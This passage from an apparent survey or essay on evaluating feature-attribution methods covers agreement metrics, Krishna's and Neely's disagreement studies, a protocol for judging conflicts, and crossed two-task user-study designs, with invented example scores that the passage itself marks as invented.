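Showing that an explanation has no useful effect requires a different test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, uses equivalence testing. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter and tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The researcher can also report the tightest limit on the effect that the data support. At the usual 5% level, this is the observed difference from chance plus 1.645 standard errors. If 52% of 100 answers are correct and chance is 50%, the limit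 is about 10 percentage points, so the experiment shows only that any benefit is probably smaller than that.

With 2,500 independent answers, the same 52% would be significantly better than guessing, but the limit would fall to 3.6 points, so the larger experiment would give much stronger evidence that the explanation is of little use.

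## Whether such tests settle the dispute better than agreement between methods

When no bug has been planted, researchers usually check an attribution method by comparing it with another one. This takes little effort and works on any model, including one whose faults nobody knows. But the result depends on how researchers measure agreement.

### How researchers measure agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned their interviewees' remarks into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the $k$ features with the largest scores in each attribution, ignoring signs. If these sets are $T_a$ and $T_b$, the measure is

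$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Three stricter versions count a shared feature only if its sign, its rank or both also match. The other two compare the order of the features the user cares about. Of the 25 interviewees, 16 looked at this kind of ordering, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. The last column of the table follows from the definitions and does not come from the paper.

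| Measure | What it counts | Average for two random attributions (seven features, top five) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | The same, with matching signs | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | The same, with matching ranks | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, with matching signs and ranks | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
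| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.50 |

With only seven features, a feature agreement of 0.7 between two top-five lists is no better than chance. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so the measure can't fall below 0.6.

Krishna's group used this setting for COMPAS, a data set with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. They explained a neural network's predictions with LIME, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but they are also the measures expected to be highest by chance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on several predictions.

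On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The high correlation is less impressive because LIME and the version of SHAP in this study are similar methods. Both fit a linear model to the outputs for partly hidden inputs, and they differ mainly in how they weight those inputs.

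On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. We would expect this pattern if the methods answer different questions, because the first two measure sensitivity and the other two measure contributions. Krishna's group lean towards the view that the disagreement reflects errors. They found similar or greater disagreement on a neural network than on logistic regression, and suggest that complex models may lead methods to produce "differently false explanations". We can't tell from their data which view is right, because nobody knew the correct attribution for any prediction.

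Practitioners don't seem to have a good way to decide either. In a second study, Krishna's group showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The reasons they gave most often were a method's theory or publication date (33%) and how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, only two proposed checking the explanations with a measure of fidelity.

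### What agreement can show

When methods make independent mistakes, their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. Suppose that a model relies on one of ten features and that each of two methods identifies it 70% of the time, otherwise picking one of the other nine at random. Both methods are right in 49% of cases and pick the same wrong feature in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. But if they go wrong on the same inputs and pick the same eye-catching feature, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

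Attribution methods sometimes make the same mistakes. In Clark's watermark experiment, all five methods highlighted the logo whether or not the network had learned it as a shortcut. Someone comparing the five maps for one network could have taken their agreement as confirmation of a shortcut, and would have needed maps from networks without the shortcut to see that it wasn't. The impossibility theorems are another reason for caution, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients share the properties that make both unreliable about small changes. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) also warn, in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, that explanations in high agreement can still be "jointly wrong".

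A developer can raise agreement between attribution methods without improving the explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that different methods' explanations agree. Two explanations of such a model may match only because it was trained to make them match.

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, reduced disagreement between methods by dividing news articles into segments and explaining each segment's summary separately. They hoped this would also make the explanations more reliable. But some agreement scores can be higher by chance when the text is shorter. Two random selections of three sentences share 15% of their sentences on average in a 20-sentence article, but 60% in a five-sentence segment. Dividing the article also changes the summary being explained, so the explanations with and without segments describe different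 outputs.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice of judging explanations by agreement to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who argued that attention weights are not an explanation because they rank words differently from other methods. Later researchers presented higher agreement as evidence that they had improved attention.

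Neely's group tested this reasoning on two language models and five data sets. They used Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of words that two methods put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. The established attribution methods averaged only 0.27 with each other, which means that they ordered about 63% of pairs alike. On DistilBERT, the more complex model, the average was 0.11. If agreement were the standard, at most one of these methods could be close to the ideal explanation. Neely and colleagues reject the standard instead, because several different rankings may be equally faithful to a model.

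The measure also gives a lot of weight to words that hardly matter. Suppose two methods agree on the two most important words in a 40-word sentence and order the other 38 at random. Only 77 of the 780 word pairs include one of the top two words, so $\tau$ averages about 0.10. A follow-up paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows a real sentence where nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" but the average correlation was 0.01.

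The follow-up recommends having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the intended use. Judging explanations by their plausibility is a poor way to find faults. The 2021 paper's recommendation to use diagnostic tests is safer, and the follow-up itself proposes building artificial data with a single correct ranking as future work.

Comparing methods is still useful for checking a broader claim about a model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heat maps changed during the last stage of training, using only the 2,430 test images that every network classified correctly both before and after that stage. The table shows how much the regions highlighted before and after overlap, where 1 means no change. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++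 are variants of Grad-CAM.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with one method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting attribute this to the methods' different computational objectives. They argue that a result from one method can't support a general claim about a model's stability, but they don't claim that explanations must agree. Comparing the methods was enough to establish their point. However, the comparison can't show whether a changed map reflects a change in what the network uses, or whether the stable maps were correct.

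### When a disagreement counts

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for finding out whether two methods really disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the score for one class, and use the same features. A score for a pixel and a score for a region are not comparable.
2. Compare their baselines and their value functions, which define what it means for a feature to be missing.
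3. Measure each method's approximation error against a more thorough calculation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks reveal no difference that could explain it.

They also give a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes these choices, the random seeds and the results of sanity checks. In their view, it would be strange if the gradient and SHAP agreed, because they compute different quantities. It is more worrying if Integrated Gradients with fixed settings ranks the features differently on different runs.

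Small choices within one method can change the explanation. Schlegel and Hänsch studied networks that detect floods in radar images, using explanations made by altering patches of the image and recording how the output changes. Differences in the size and shape of the patches and in the values that replaced them were enough to produce contradictory maps. One replacement was the lowest value in the image. Calm water usually looks dark on radar, so this may add apparent flood water when the aim is to remove evidence.

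The protocol would be useful for the comparisons by Neely's group. They found an average correlation of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both aim to approximate SHAP's values. On DistilBERT the correlation was between 0.04 and 0.18. Neely's group conclude only that the two are not interchangeable, but disagreement is stronger evidence of error here than usual, because when two approximations of the same quantity are far apart, at least one is inaccurate. Comparing both with a more thorough calculation would show which one, and whether they differ on the important words or only in the order of the trivial ones.

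But two methods can still disagree after the four steps without either being wrong. For example, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$ has an output of 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives the features 1/3 and 2/3, because the output is more sensitive to $x_2$ along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because neither changes the output without the other. Both calculations are exact and use the same output, features and baseline. They differ because they use different paths between baseline and input. The four steps don't cover the path, although Sarpong and Commey include it in their general principle. Exact methods that also use the same path have little reason left to differ.

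The protocol can therefore dismiss many apparent conflicts and identify some calculation errors, but it can't show which method helps someone find a fault.

### Two methods and two tasks

A downstream test provides evidence that doesn't come from any attribution method. If experimenters paste a hospital tag onto an X-ray and the prediction changes, they know that the model responds to the tag, whatever the heat maps show. They can then discover that two methods are both misleading even though they agree, or both useful even though they conflict.

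A test with only one task can fairly be criticized for showing only which method suits that task. If people find a planted watermark with one method and not with another, the second method might still be more useful for some other question. A test with two tasks can answer this criticism. The following argument does not come from a published paper, and all its scores are invented.

Suppose two methods give conflicting scores for a watermark, and people use them in two tasks on the same models. In one task, people judge whether erasing the watermark would change the prediction, and in the other, whether fading it slightly would. The right answer in each task is yes for half of the models and no for the rest, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A separate group of people does each task with each method.

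| Possible result | Method A, erasing | Method A, fading | Method B, erasing | Method B, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 80% | 55% | 55% | 80% |
| One method ahead | 80% | 80% | 52% | 51% |
| Neither helps | 51% | 49% | 52% | 50% |

Each method gives people reliable information about one question and little about the other, which favours the view that the methods answer different questions. A method that simply misdescribed the model would be unlikely to lead people to the right answer 80% of the time. The scores may still contain some errors, but error alone would not produce this pattern.

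If people score 80% on both tasks with method A and near 50% with method B, method B is probably wrong or useless for these purposes. Its defender can still say that it helps with a third question, but then has to name that question, and experimenters can test whether method B helps people answer it. This is the main advantage of such tests over arguing from the definitions alone.

Four scores near 50% would not settle the dispute, because both methods' maps may lack the answer, the tasks may be too hard, or people may be unable to read the maps. If all four scores were 80%, both methods would be useful and their disagreement would not matter for these tasks.

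Each task needs an even split between cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no. A method that highlights every watermark regardless of the model will do very well in a task where the answer is always yes and very badly in one where it is always no, which could look like a crossed result. This is probably why Guided Backpropagation had opposed scores for known signals and false alarms in Adebayo's study, so those scores are not evidence that the method can be used to answer a special question.

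Detecting a crossover also requires either a large effect or a large experiment. With 100 independent answers for each of the four scores, the invented crossover is more than five standard errors from zero. If the scores were 65% and 55% instead of 80% and 55%, it would be only about two.

### Objections to planted bugs

Planted bugs may be easier to find than natual ones. Casper and colleagues found that networks tend to learn planted backdoors unusually strongly, and a bright logo in a fixed corner isn't typical of the faults that concern hospitals. So a success with a planted bug doesn't show that a method will work on a natural one. A failure is usually more informative, because a method that can't reveal a strong, visible shortcut is unlikely to reveal a weak one. This doesn't always hold, because a pasted patch might disturb a network in a way that no natural feature does. Sarpong and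 Commey list a related limit of shortcut tests, which is that the planted task has to match the fault the user is looking for.

This objection weakens the argument about the two readings less, because one clear case, even an artificial one, is enough to show that two conflicting methods can both be informative. Recommending either method to a hospital, however, requires evidence about faults like the hospital's.

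Proof that a model uses a feature also doesn't determine what score the feature should get. If pasting a tag onto an X-ray changes 90% of predictions, the model responds to the tag, but that result doesn't establish how much credit the tag should get compared with the bones. This problem arose in Adebayo's 2020 background test, where most methods scored moderately against one answer key and very well against another. Any test that compares a map directly with a mask needs such a key. Tests in which people judge whether erasing the tag would change the prediction don't need one, because running the model supplies the answer, but they can't show whether a score of 0.4 should have been 0.3.

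People may also fail for reasons unrelated to the method, such as misreading the colours or giving up. A simulated reader can help show whether the scores contained the answer. Success needs checking too, since even random highlights raised accuracy in the hotel review experiment. A good experiment therefore needs one group without attributions and another with meaningless ones. Sarpong and Commey note that user studies are expensive and often have low statistical power, and these extra groups make both problems worse.

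The most serious objection to such tests is that the choice of task can decide which method wins. If the only task is to say which features a model uses, Shapley values that break correlations have an advantage from the start over those that respect them. Adding a second task doesn't remove this problem, because someone has to choose that one too. Supporters of each method could name a task in advance, provided that both tasks are about the model and have answers that experimenters can check. Even then, the result would show only which questions each method answers. A hospital may need to know the effect of erasing a tag or of fading it, depending on what it plans to do, and no experiment on attributions can settle which it needs.

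### The two-feature example as a crossed test

The small example from Janzing and colleagues illustrates a crossed result without noise. Two binary features are always equal, the model outputs feature 1, and the input is (1, 1). Two variations turn this into a pair of tasks. In one, the model outputs feature 2 instead. In the other, the model still outputs feature 1, but the features are independent. The variations and the conclusion drawn from them are not in their paper.

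| Question | Case | Right answer | Shapley values, correlation broken | Shapley values, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use feature 2? | Model outputs feature 1, features equal | No | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Does the model use feature 2? | Model outputs feature 2, features equal | Yes | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Does feature 2 alone help predict the output? | Model outputs feature 1, features equal | Yes | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
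| Does feature 2 alone help predict the output? | Model outputs feature 1, features independent | No | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |

For the question about use, the correlation-respecting values are the same in both cases, so no reader can tell the cases apart from them, and anyone who relies on them gets 50% right on average. The correlation-breaking values differ, so a reader can use them to get a perfect score. For the question about prediction, a reader can find the answer from the correlation-respecting values but has to guess from the correlation-breaking ones, which are the same in both cases.

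One version therefore scores 100% and 50%, and the other 50% and 100%, as the question reading predicts. Sarpong and Commey's protocol would also class the conflict as a difference in value functions. The table also shows that each version contains an answer the other lacks.

Janzing's group are still right that (1/4, 1/4) would mislead a developer who took it to show which features the model uses, but the developer would be misinterpreting a correct calculation. The question about prediction does depend on the data, and someone who considers (1/4, 1/4) an error might object that it concerns the data more than the model. But it is the model's output that feature 2 helps to predict.

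### How close the published studies come

None of the studies of people so far has the full crossed design, with two conflicting methods and two questions about the same models. The closest is the experiment by Chen, Johnson and colleagues on simulated readers. People did better with LIME on the furniture task (69% against 41%) and with SHAP on the missing-values task (67% against 48%), so the results cross almost as clearly as the invented ones. SHAP failed on the furniture task even though its scores described the price model correctly, because those scores did not contain the answer. This reversal is better evidence for the question reading than any measure of agreement between methods, though Chen's group presented the experiment as a test of their simulations and not as a contribution to this dispute.

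The study falls short of the full design because its two tasks used different models and different data. Nobody checked whether LIME and SHAP conflicted on the same predictions, and SHAP's advantage in the second task might have come from the income data. Only the missing-values task involved a planted bug, and just 20 people saw each display.

In 2020, Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared correlation-breaking and correlation-respecting Shapley values on two tests with objective answers. The correlation-breaking values did better at changing loan predictions, while the correlation-respecting ones did better at recovering the genes behind a simulated drug response. Neither test involved people, and the correct answers in the gene test concerned the drug response rather than the model.

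The reversals in several other studies are weaker evidence than they look. In Colin's experiments, the gradient method was among the best for the leaves and among the least useful for the huskies. But participants had to predict the classifier's output in both cases, so the change may show only that different maps suit different pictures. In Denain and Steinhardt's study, Integrated Gradients was better at detecting spurious features and Guided Backpropagation at detecting backdoors. But there were only ten such networks, and the question was again always whether the network was abnormal.

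The border study by Achtibat's group resembles the case where one method does better. People using Concept Relevance Propagation did better than those using Integrated Gradients, both when the classifier relied on the border and when it ignored it. This counts against Integrated Gradients for detecting such a border, but the study covered only one question, so it doesn't show that the method gives a wrong answer to every question.
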